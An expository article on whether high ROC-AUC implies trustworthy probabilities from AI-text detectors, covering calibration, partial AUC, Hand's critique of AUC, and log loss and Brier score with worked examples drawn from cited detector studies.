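# Calibration and log loss of AI-text detectors: does a high ROC-AUC guarantee trustworthy probabilities?

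## What a text detector's probability claims

An AI-text detector is a classifier that gives a piece of writing a score for being AI-written, meaning written by a language model such as ChatGPT. Teachers run detectors on essays, editors on submissions, and platforms on reviews and posts. Most products show the score as a percentage. Developers tend to report a detector's quality as a single figure, the ROC-AUC (AUC for short), which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one.

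Suppose a detector with an AUC of 0.99 returns "95% AI" for a student's essay. The high AUC doesn't justify the natural reading, that there is a one in twenty chance the student wrote it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector could keep that order nearly perfect while giving probabilities that are all far too high. To interpret the 95%, the teacher needs to know where it comes from and which event it is the probability of.

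### Where the number comes from

Some detectors are fine-tuned encoders. The developer takes a general-purpose network that turns a text into a vector, adds a small output layer, and trains the whole on texts labelled human or AI. The output layer produces a logit $z$, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. If the network has one logit per class, the softmax does the same job by dividing each $e^{z_k}$ by the sum of them all; with two classes this is just the sigmoid of the difference between the logits. OSM-Det, a detector for social-media posts, works this way. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, ran it on disaster posts: a Longformer network takes up to 512 tokens (word pieces) of a post, and the score is the softmax value for the AI class.

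Scores like these have the best claim to be probabilities, because training normally minimises log loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are true. But those probabilities describe the training texts, in the proportions in which the developer mixed them. The figure on the screen may also differ considerably from the softmax output. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector that splits a long document into windows, combines their outputs using an aggregate such as the average, median or maximum, and then passes the result through a remapping function. A maximum over windows is not automatically the probability of anything about the whole document, so someone has to check it against outcomes before treating it as one.

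Zero-shot detectors need no labelled training texts. They compute a statistic from the probabilities that existing language models assign to the words of the text. The simplest is perplexity, which is low when a model finds each next token likely, as it tends to for machine writing. Perplexity fails when the prompt was odd. Asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote a paragraph with a higher perplexity than typical human prose. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, correct for this by dividing by a baseline:

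$$B(s) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

The numerator is the log-perplexity of text $s$ under one model, $M_1$. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how unlikely the next-token predictions of a closely related model, $M_2$, are under $M_1$ on the same text. The capybara paragraph gets $B = 0.73$, below the threshold of 0.901, so it is classified as machine-written. DetectGPT gave the same paragraph 0.14, below its threshold of 0.17, and classified it as human. GPTZero, in its version at the time, gave it 49.71%. Of the three scores, only GPTZero's is on a probability scale. Reading $B = 0.73$ as a 73% chance of AI authorship would also get the direction wrong, because lower values of $B$ point to a machine.

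Fast-DetectGPT, another zero-shot method, has a statistic closer to what a statistician would call a z-score. In the version that Zhou and Zhan ran it is

$$d = \frac{\sum_t (\ell_t - \mu_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \nu_t}}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of the token that actually occurs at position $t$, and $\mu_t$ and $\nu_t$ are the mean and variance that a reference model would lead one to expect there. Large values point to a machine. How large a value makes AI authorship 95% likely is a question the formula leaves entirely open.

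A sigmoid can make such a statistic look like a probability, and Adam and colleagues applied one to the Binoculars score in their comparison of detectors. If the logit is $-B$, for example, the capybara paragraph gets 0.33, a text exactly on the threshold gets 0.29, and a text with $B = 1.1$, well on the human side, gets 0.25. The texts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But every text falls in a narrow band, and there is no reason for any of the values to match a frequency.

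The third family consists of general-purpose language models prompted to classify the text. Zhou and Zhan prompted models to answer HUMAN or AI and then, instead of parsing the reply, summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer. With $L_{\text{AI}}$ and $L_{\text{HUMAN}}$ for the two sums, the score is $\sigma(L_{\text{AI}} - L_{\text{HUMAN}})$. This is the probability that the model outputs "AI", given that it outputs one of the two answers. It is not the probability that the text is AI-written, and rewording the prompt can change it even when the text stays the same. Users without access to token probabilities can prompt the model for a percentage, but the model generates that number as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often such texts are AI-written.

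Detectors often give a label without a probability. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts written by the same models, and asked for a label and an explanation. Mean accuracy rose from 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 93.7% for those from 2026. Recent models are therefore good detectors, at least on this benchmark, but they can give a borderline text and an obvious one the same label, "machine". The accuracy describes the average verdict, so it is not much help in judging a particular set of essays.

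### What it would take for 95% to be right

To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold and flags every text that scores at or above it. (Binoculars tends to give AI text lower scores, so its user first flips the sign.) The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts flagged, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written texts flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

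Both rates start from texts of known authorship. The teacher starts from the other end, with a score and an unknown author, and for that direction the prevalence matters too: the share of AI-written texts in the pile under examination. Where AI-written essays are rare, the same evidence deserves less belief. What the teacher wants is a property of the scores themselves, calibration. Write $Y = 1$ if the text is AI-written and $Y = 0$ if a person wrote it. A detector is calibrated if

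$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{score} = p) = p$$

for every score $p$ that it gives out. Of a thousand essays scored 0.95, about 950 should be AI-written and about fifty should not.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In his classic 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run. Meteorologists had already been checking their forecasts this way for some years, also under the name "reliability", and Dawid cites their finding that experienced forecasters are fairly well calibrated. For each forecast value $\omega$, one takes the days with a forecast near $\omega$, finds the proportion $p$ on which it rained, and plots $p$ against $\omega$. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. This check doesn't require knowing the "true" probability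 of rain on a given day, or believing that there is one, so it also works for texts, where authorship is already settled and only the reader is uncertain.

Dawid also points out that calibration guarantees little. A forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, if 20% of a school's essays are AI-written, a detector that gives every essay a score of 0.2 is also calibrated, but it can't distinguish AI-written essays from human-written ones, and its AUC is 0.5, the value for random guessing.

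Calibration is a property of groups of texts, so a single verdict generally can't confirm or refute it. If the essay scored 0.95 turns out to be the student's own work, that doesn't prove the detector is bad, because one in twenty essays with that score should be human-written. The exception is a score of exactly 0 or 1, which a single counterexample refutes, though a displayed "100%" may be a rounded 99.6%. Small groups also provide little evidence. If the 0.95 is exactly right and a teacher collects twenty independent essays with that score, there is about a 36% chance that none are human-written and about a 26% chance that two or more are. *The calibration question* (1984) makes the general point about human assessors: calibration characterises someone's whole body of opinion, not their opinion about a particular event.

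A detector's probabilities can be accurate on average across a set of texts but wrong for each group within it. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.80 to 1,000 texts, half of them long essays and half short posts. If 475 of the essays and 325 of the posts are AI-written, the score matches the overall frequency of 800 in 1,000. But an essay with that score has a 95% chance of being AI-written and a post has a 65% chance, so 0.80 is too low for essays and too high for posts. A teacher who marks essays needs the 95% figure, which a good average over everything the vendor tested doesn't provide.

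It helps to ask separately whether a detector's scores rank texts well, whether they match actual frequencies, and whether they do so for the kind of text at hand. Even ranking depends on the kind of text. In tests by Adam and colleagues on texts from four recent models, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.835 on essays and 0.40 on scientific abstracts, which is worse than guessing. (This was a competitor's test, and it used the fairly old Llama 2 models for scoring.) Zhou and Zhan tested fourteen off-the-shelf configurations on disaster posts, and the best AUC was 0.517. When they set thresholds for few false positives on posts from some disasters and applied them to posts from others, the best configuration caught 3.6% of the AI-written posts.

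The researchers raised the AUC of OSM-Det to 0.817 by retraining its last layer on disaster posts, but the gain is hard to trust. On the narrower task of telling original human posts from factual AI ones, the retrained detector reached 0.733, while a classifier that used only seven surface features of the text reached 0.784. After the researchers evened out the surface differences between the two sets, the detector's AUC fell to 0.594. A detector that relies on surface differences particular to one dataset can pass any ranking or calibration test on that dataset and still be wrong about the next batch of posts.

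### The probability of what?

All this assumes that the percentage is a probability, but several well-known products report the share of the text that is AI-written. If three pages of a ten-page report were pasted in from a chatbot, the report is 30% AI-written. For a detector that has found those three pages, the probability that the report contains AI text is close to 1 and the probability that AI wrote all of it is close to 0, so 30% is a very poor estimate of either.

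Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines its percentage as the amount of qualifying text that likely came from a language model. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) likewise explains that 30% on a ten-page paper means roughly three pages of AI text. The University of Wisconsin–Superior's guide for teaching staff, *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*, instead says that a higher Turnitin score means a submission is more likely to have been generated or manipulated with AI. That may well hold as a rule of thumb, but it could lead a teacher to read 30% as "probably innocent" when it means that about 30% of the text likely came from AI. Testing a share also requires comparing it with the measured proportion of AI text in each document, so the formula for calibration above doesn't apply.

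GPTZero is unusually explicit that its percentage is meant as a probability. *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, a post by Adam on the company's site, explains that "50% AI" from a two-class detector could mean either that the whole document is equally likely to be AI or human, or that half of it is certainly AI. GPTZero therefore gives a probability for each of three classes: entirely human, entirely AI and mixed. This changed the meaning of "AI probability", and GPTZero warned users in 2024 that the figure might look lower than under the older two-class model. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of a document scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human, and explains these figures as times out of 100, without referring to parts of the document.

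The frequency claim appears most plainly in the instructions for programmers. According to GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?*, 90% means that the detector is correct 90% of the time on similar documents. This is close to Dawid's wording of calibration, but "similar" is undefined. The claim also covers whichever class the detector rates most probable, so it could hold overall even if the errors were concentrated in the "AI" verdicts, which are the ones that get students into trouble.

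GPTZero shows a verbal grade beside the percentage. Its current help page, updated in October 2026, lists an error rate under 2% for "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident", and 14% or higher for "uncertain". A calibrated 95% prediction would be wrong 5% of the time, which falls between the rates for the first two grades. Adam had earlier put the error rate for the top grade at under 1%, but stressed that this was an average and that the rate was lower for some kinds of document and higher for others.

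GPTZero also remaps low-confidence AI and mixed predictions to human ones. Adam and colleagues explain that it does this because most users never set a threshold and a false accusation does harm. The policy is humane, but it can conflict with the remapping's other aim, which is to improve calibration. If many of the doubtful texts are AI-written, moving them towards "human" makes the stated probability of AI too low. A cautious threshold would protect writers just as well without changing the probability. All of these statements describe what GPTZero intends its numbers to mean, and measurements are needed to check whether the numbers behave that way.

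Any such measurement requires first deciding what counts as AI-written, and sources disagree about polished text. Zhou and Zhan label a human post as human even if a language model has lightly proofread it. GPTZero's guide counts "mixed" as the correct answer for its worked example, a human article polished by ChatGPT. Adam and colleagues (2026) treat "polished" as a subclass of AI. These cases involve different amounts of editing, but the labels would differ even for the same document. A score of 0.9 that is well calibrated under one labelling scheme can therefore be badly off under another.

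## What ROC-AUC measures and what it ignores

A detector with a fixed threshold has one FPR and one TPR. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing and both rates are 0. As the threshold drops past one text at a time, each AI-written text raises the TPR by a step and each human-written text raises the FPR by a step, until the detector flags everything and both rates are 1. The curve is therefore a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, and the AUC is the area under it.

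In the table, two made-up detectors, A and B, score the same ten texts, five written by AI and five by humans. Both rank the texts in the same order, so they have the same ROC curve. The last two columns of each row give the true and false positive rates when the threshold equals that text's score.

| Author | Score from A | Score from B | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.95 | 0.99999 | 0 | 0.2 |
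| AI | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.4 |
| AI | 0.85 | 0.9998 | 0 | 0.6 |
| AI | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 0 | 0.8 |
| human | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| AI | 0.55 | 0.998 | 0.2 | 1 |
| human | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 1 |
| human | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 1 |
| human | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 |
| human | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has height 0.8 over the first fifth of its width and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96.

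Counting pairs gives the same number. Five AI texts and five human texts make 25 pairs, and the AI text has the higher score in 24 of them. The exception is the human text in fifth place, which sits just above the AI text in sixth. The two calculations agree because each human text contributes a strip of width 1/5 to the area, and the height of the strip is the share of AI texts that score above it. Adding up the strips counts the correctly ordered pairs. In general,

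$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(S_{\text{AI}} > S_{\text{human}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{AI}} = S_{\text{human}})$$

where $S_{\text{AI}}$ and $S_{\text{human}}$ are the scores of a randomly chosen AI-written text and a randomly chosen human-written one.

### Same order, same AUC

Applying a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score leaves the AUC unchanged. Since $g(s) > g(s')$ exactly when $s > s'$, and $g(s) = g(s')$ exactly when $s = s'$, each pair of scores keeps its order or remains tied.

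Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.96, but B's probabilities are much less accurate. At a threshold of 0.5, A flags six texts, five of them AI-written. B flags all ten, because its lowest score, which belongs to a human text, is 0.90. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, is 0.27 for A and 2.07 for B (lower is better). B's ranking is still usable, since a threshold of 0.995 would flag the same six texts that A flags at 0.5, but nobody could work out that threshold from the AUC.

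A simple fault can produce scores like B's. Adding 5 to every logit, which a single constant in a network's output layer can do, turns a score of 0.01 into 0.60 and a score of 0.50 into 0.993 without changing the AUC. However, the transformation must be strictly increasing, because ties between human and AI texts can change the AUC. If B displays whole percentages, its top six texts all show "100%", the human text among them ties with all five AI texts, and the AUC drops to 0.90.

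Strictly increasing transformations of a classifier's scores leave its ROC-AUC unchanged, and statisticians who work with ROC curves take this for granted. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, allows a classifier's score to be an unspecified increasing transformation of an estimated probability. The AUC of a detector like Binoculars, whose statistic was never on a probability scale, can therefore be compared directly with that of a fine-tuned network. For the same reason, AUC can't show whether a detector's probabilities are calibrated.

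A milder version of B turned up in a test on Kazakh. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual network, mDeBERTa, on human and machine passages, then ran it on 1,530 human passages that predate ChatGPT and 1,274 machine ones. The AUC was 0.998, so the ranking carried over to new human writing, but the default threshold of 0.5 was wrong for it. At that threshold, the detector flagged 7.6% of the human passages and 24.4% of human excerpts cut to fifty words. Ozaman attributes part of the problem with short excerpts to the training data, where machine texts tended to be shorter, so brevity counted as evidence of machine writing.

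Good calibration doesn't imply a good AUC either. On a balanced set, the earlier detector that gives every essay the same score would be calibrated at 0.5, with an AUC of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, well below B's 2.07. Its score correctly reflects that it can't tell the texts apart, whereas B's scores wrongly indicate near-certainty that five human writers used AI.

### Prevalence drops out

Each rate on the ROC curve is calculated from texts of one class only, so the curve doesn't depend on how many texts of each class there are. If each human text in the table appeared ten times, there would be 5 AI texts and 50 human ones. The AI text would score higher in 240 of 250 pairs, so the AUC would still be 0.96. Detector A at a threshold of 0.5 would still have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.2, but it would flag ten human texts along with the five AI ones. Only a third of the flagged texts would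 be AI, compared with five in six before.

This stability makes ROC-AUC useful for comparing detectors across datasets with different mixtures of human and AI text, but ROC-AUC does not measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, which someone needs to know before acting on a flag. Thorat and Caines (2025) make this criticism in *DACTYL*, a detection benchmark, and report average precision alongside the AUC. Average precision penalises a detector for giving human texts very high scores, the errors that make users stop trusting it.

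### An average over thresholds nobody would use

The area under the ROC curve equals its average height, so AUC is the average TPR across all FPRs from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Half of the weight therefore goes to thresholds that flag more than half of all human writers, which no school would use. A common target is an FPR of 1%, and FPRs below that get only 1% of the weight.

How little AUC guarantees in that strip is easy to calculate. The TPR never falls as the FPR rises, so between 0 and some limit $\alpha$ it is at most $\mathrm{TPR}(\alpha)$, and beyond $\alpha$ it is at most 1. Hence $\mathrm{AUC} \le \alpha\,\mathrm{TPR}(\alpha) + (1-\alpha)$, which rearranges to

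$$\mathrm{TPR}(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{\alpha}.$$

An AUC of 0.999 guarantees that some threshold catches 90% of AI texts at an FPR of 1% or less. With an AUC of 0.99, there may be no threshold that catches any AI texts at that FPR. For example, a detector could score slightly more than 1% of human texts above every AI text and rank everything else perfectly. Its AUC would be almost 0.99, but its TPR at 1% FPR would be zero.

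Real detectors come close to this. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, compared Binoculars, using its original pair of Falcon models, with a RoBERTa network fine-tuned on the output of the model to be detected. The human texts were scientific articles from arXiv, BBC news, and stories from a Reddit forum. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote counterparts of similar length from the title, news summary or story prompt, though the Anthropic models did only the articles and stories. Each dataset was half human and half machine text, with about 4,000 texts per genre for most of the OpenAI models, 667 for GPT-4.1 and 800 for the rest. Texts were at most 256 tokens long.

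The thesis reports both the AUC and the TPR at 1% FPR for Binoculars on the OpenAI models, using the same data. Each cell below gives them in that order.

| Genre | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 0.99, 62% | 0.88, 0% | 0.93, 0% | 0.80, 0% |
| News | 0.99, 41% | 0.97, 1% | 0.85, 9% | 0.95, 11% |
| Stories | 0.99, 99% | 0.98, 40% | 0.91, 27% | 0.97, 30% |

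The contrast is clearest in the GPT-3.5 column, where the AUC is 0.99 for all three genres but the share of AI texts caught is 41%, 62% or 99%, depending on the genre. Judged by AUC, GPT-4o news looks much easier to detect than GPT-4.1 news (0.97 against 0.85), yet at 1% FPR Binoculars catches less of it. (David's discussion also puts the TPR for GPT-4.1 news below 1%, but the thesis's table has 9%.) The fine-tuned RoBERTa did well on both measures, with AUCs of at least 0.99 and TPRs of at least 97% on the same models. Someone choosing a detector for GPT-4o news by AUC would see 0.97 for Binoculars and 1.00 for RoBERTa, and might pick Binoculars to avoid the work of training, even though its TPR is 1% and RoBERTa's is 100%.

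Some of these figures rest on few texts. The GPT-4.1 sets contain about 333 human texts each, so an FPR of 1% means about three texts, and a few unusual ones could push the TPR to zero. Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-4o sets are six times larger and show the same collapse. Binoculars also doesn't always collapse at a low FPR. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, a benchmark of 150–500-word human texts and their machine counterparts, ran it with the same Falcon models on the output of four small open models, and it caught 93.5% at 1% FPR. Ozaman ran it on Kazakh with newer scoring models and got an AUC of 0.931 and a TPR of 50.3% at a threshold set for 1% FPR. On academic text from GPT-4.1, David's AUC was nearly the same, at 0.93, but the TPR was 0%, so the AUC doesn't determine the TPR at a low FPR.

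ROC-AUC can also mislead when two detectors' ROC curves cross, because the detector with the larger area may be worse at every threshold anyone would use. Such crossings are common. Hand cites a 1998 comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that dominated all the others.

Researchers have responded by measuring the left-hand strip of the ROC curve directly. Perrone and Romano use the TPR at 1% FPR as their main metric and AUC as a secondary one. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) takes the area under the curve only for FPRs from 0 to 5% and divides it by 0.05 to get the average TPR over that range. Thorat and Caines rank detectors mainly by a two-way partial AUC, which sets a minimum TPR as well as a maximum FPR.

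These measures are harder to estimate. Ozaman set thresholds for the fine-tuned detectors on 391 human passages and calculated that, with so few passages, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 1% can give an actual FPR anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. Results also vary between training runs. When David trained a stronger detector on text from all four OpenAI models and set the FPR at 0.1%, three runs that differed only in their random seed detected 11%, 22% and 68% of GPT-3.5's texts.

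None of these measures assesses calibration. An increasing transformation of the scores leaves the entire ROC curve unchanged, including every point and partial area, so detectors A and B would tie on all of them. A good TPR at 1% FPR shows that a good threshold exists, even if the share of AI-written texts among those scored 0.95 is far from 95%.

### Choosing what to read first

Calibration matters little when an editor needs only a ranking. Suppose the editor has ten submissions and time to examine four. With either detector, the four highest-scoring submissions are all AI-written, so B's inaccurate probabilities do no harm.

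AUC has an exact meaning here. Suppose the editor will examine some proportion of the submissions, starting from the top, and every proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Hand gives the average share of AI texts that such a review would catch. With $\pi$ for the prevalence of AI text, it is

$$\frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUC}.$$

If 20% of submissions are AI-written, an AUC of 0.96 gives 87%, a perfect ranking gives 90%, and a random one gives 50%. (Even a perfect ranking falls short of 100%, because some of the budgets are too small to cover all the AI texts.)

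An editor who already knows how many texts they can check can use a more suitable metric than this average. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend AUC when there is a quota of uncertain size, and precision or recall within the top $K$ texts when $K$ is known.

### Hand's criticism

Researchers also use AUC to summarize how well a classifier will sort texts into two classes before anyone has chosen a threshold. Hand argues that AUC is incoherent for this purpose.

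Suppose a false accusation does harm $c$ and a missed AI text does harm $1-c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If a text has probability $p$ of being AI-written, the expected harm is $c(1-p)$ from flagging it and $(1-c)p$ from letting it pass. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when $p > c$. A teacher who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss has $c = 0.9$ and should flag only texts whose probability exceeds 0.9.

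An evaluator who doesn't know $c$ can average over it: find the lowest expected cost $R(c)$ that the detector allows for each $c$, then weight the values of $c$ by how plausible they are. Hand showed that AUC amounts to such an average, but with peculiar weights. In the form that Flores and colleagues give,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R(p(X))\right]}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $p(X)$ is the calibrated probability for a randomly drawn text $X$. The values of $c$ in the average are the detector's own probabilities. (They are the probabilities that its scores would have after an ideal remapping, so there is no conflict with the invariance proof.)

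If a calibrated detector gives probabilities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, AUC assesses it as if a false accusation were about as bad as a miss. If its probabilities are mostly near 0.05 or 0.95, AUC assesses it as if a false accusation were nineteen times as bad as a miss, or one nineteenth as bad. But how bad it is to accuse an innocent student depends on the school and the student, not on which detector the school uses. Hand compares evaluating classifiers with AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

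Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses one distribution of $c$ for every classifier. Hand proposed Beta(2,2) as the default, which is symmetric and peaks at equal costs. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) later recommended an asymmetric default for unbalanced classes. Whichever default they use, evaluators have to check that it fits their problem. Beta(2,2) puts less than 3% of the weight on cases where a false accusation is at least nine times as bad as a miss, though many teachers would judge it to be that bad. Hand did advise researchers to also report a version with their own cost distribution.

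Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the probability of ranking a random pair correctly involves no costs at all, so as a measure of ranking AUC is perfectly coherent. They also defended it as a measure of classification. Hand's result assumes that users pick the best threshold for their costs, and real users often can't. Suppose instead that a user draws a text at random and takes its score as the threshold, while $c$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With balanced classes, the expected loss is then

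$$\frac{1-\mathrm{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

on the same scale as an error rate. The distribution of costs is now the same for every detector, and a higher AUC always means a lower loss. The 1/4 is the price of choosing thresholds so carelessly, and even a perfect ranking pays it.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that AUC is coherent when the threshold depends on how many texts the user can check. They object that using a random text's score as the threshold makes the user as likely to want to examine almost all the texts as hardly any, which is seldom true. They also restate the criticism without referring to how serious each kind of error is. If each text is classified by its own probability, beliefs about where the threshold will lie, at 0.9 say, should not depend on the method that produced the probability,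 but under AUC they must.

The two sides now disagree less about the mathematics than about which users they have in mind. An editor with a reading queue can reasonably check a text with a probability of 0.91 in a quiet week and skip it in a busy one. But a teacher's decision whether to accuse a student shouldn't depend on how suspicious the classmates' essays look. For separate decisions like this, with uncertain costs, Flores and colleagues recommend the Brier score and log loss, which weight the possible costs in the same way for every detector and also reflect the difference between A and B.

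## Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score each compare a detector's score for a text with the text's true label, then average the result over the test set. If text $i$ has score $p_i$ and label $y_i$ (1 for AI-written, 0 for human-written), then over $n$ texts

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)^2$$

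For each text, one of the two logarithm terms is zero, so the log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A score of 0.8 gives a log loss of 0.22 and a Brier score of 0.04 if the text is AI-written, or 1.61 and 0.64 if a person wrote it.

Glenn Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score back at least to a 1952 paper by Good. The sign and scale of both scores vary from paper to paper. Gneiting and Raftery treat them as rewards, so higher is better, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature treats them as losses. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both classes, which doubles every value. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026), a report on detectors built for a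 competition, uses "Brier Score" to mean 1 minus the mean squared gap, so a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.75 even though it doesn't distinguish AI text from human text.

### Why the true probability does best

Suppose a detector gives the score $p$ to a large group of texts, and a share $q$ of them are AI-written. The average log loss over the group is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

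The derivative is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss falls until $p$ reaches $q$ and rises from there. Any number other than the true frequency costs more. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. (A loss that is merely proper allows ties: some other answer may do as well as the truth, but none does better.)

At $p = q$ the loss equals the entropy of $q$, which no choice of score can get below. The excess over that minimum is

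$$L(p)-L(q) = q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a stated distribution is from the true one.

In a group where 70% of the texts are AI-written, a detector that gives every text a probability of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61. A detector that gives every text 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01 on each AI-written text but 4.61 on each human-written one, for an average of 1.39. Its overconfidence therefore adds 0.78 to the expected log loss. Accuracy is the same for both detectors, because at a threshold of 0.5 they both flag every text and are right 70% of the time.

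For the Brier score the algebra is simpler:

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The expected Brier score is again lowest at $p=q$, and at any other $p$ it exceeds that minimum by $(p-q)^2$. In the same group, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 0.99 gives 0.294.

The average absolute gap, $|y-p|$, is not a proper scoring rule, although it resembles the Brier score. In this group it is 0.42 for a detector that outputs 0.7 and only 0.30 for one that outputs 1. A developer who used it to choose between models would therefore favor exaggerated probabilities.

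### A loss needs a baseline

The lowest achievable loss depends on how hard the texts are to classify, and it is zero only if every text's true probability is 0 or 1. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, compares three populations in which half the cases are positive. The best possible expected Brier score is 0.25 if every case has a true probability of one half, about 0.17 if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0 if they are all exactly 0 or 1. A single loss value is therefore little guide to how good a detector is, and comparing values from different test sets can be badly misleading.

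The usual baseline is a detector that outputs the prevalence $\pi$ for every text. Its log loss is the entropy $-\pi\ln\pi-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$, and its Brier score is $\pi(1-\pi)$.

| Share of AI text | Log loss of the constant forecast | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.0099 |

A log loss of 0.25 is good on a balanced set, but on a set with 5% AI text it is worse than predicting a 5% probability of AI for every text.

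A detector that always answers 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the mix of human and AI texts. A detector with higher losses than these gives worse probabilities than always answering 0.5. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had a log loss of 1.16 and a Brier score of 0.319 on a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

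Flores and colleagues suggest building the baseline into the number. The Brier skill score is

$$1-\frac{\text{Brier score}}{\pi(1-\pi)},$$

which is 1 for a detector that is certain and right about everything, 0 for the constant forecast, and negative for anything worse. In their example a model has a Brier score of 0.1 where the prevalence is 20%. The baseline is 0.16, so the skill score is 37.5%. Dividing the log loss by the entropy gives the corresponding figure for log loss.

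Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because a forecaster can gain by hedging, though for the Brier skill score the gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. This impropriety hardly matters when comparing finished detectors on one test set, because their skill scores share a denominator and therefore rank them exactly as the loss does.

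A low Brier score also doesn't prove that a detector is calibrated, as Hoessly stresses. Suppose 5% of texts are AI-written and a detector gives every text a probability of 0.15. That is three times the true frequency, yet the detector's Brier score is only 0.0575. A perfectly calibrated detector that gives every text 0.5 on a balanced set gets a worse score, 0.25. The Brier score combines the difficulty of the texts, the detector's ability to tell them apart and the accuracy of its probabilities, so readers can't tell from the score alone which of these is responsible.

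On a few hundred texts, a worse detector can also get a better score by chance. Hoessly recommends reporting a bootstrap confidence interval, which comes from recomputing the score on many random resamples of the test texts.

### Confident errors

The two losses differ most when a detector is confident and wrong. The table gives the cost of a single human-written text.

| Score given to a human text | Log loss | Brier score |
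|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.998 |
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 0.999998 |

When a detector gives a human-written text a high probability of being AI-generated, each extra nine in that probability adds about 2.3 to the text's log loss. The Brier score hardly changes, because it is already 0.98 at a probability of 0.99 and can't exceed 1. Yet between 0.99 and 0.999999, the stated odds that the text is AI-generated rise from 99:1 to about 1,000,000:1.

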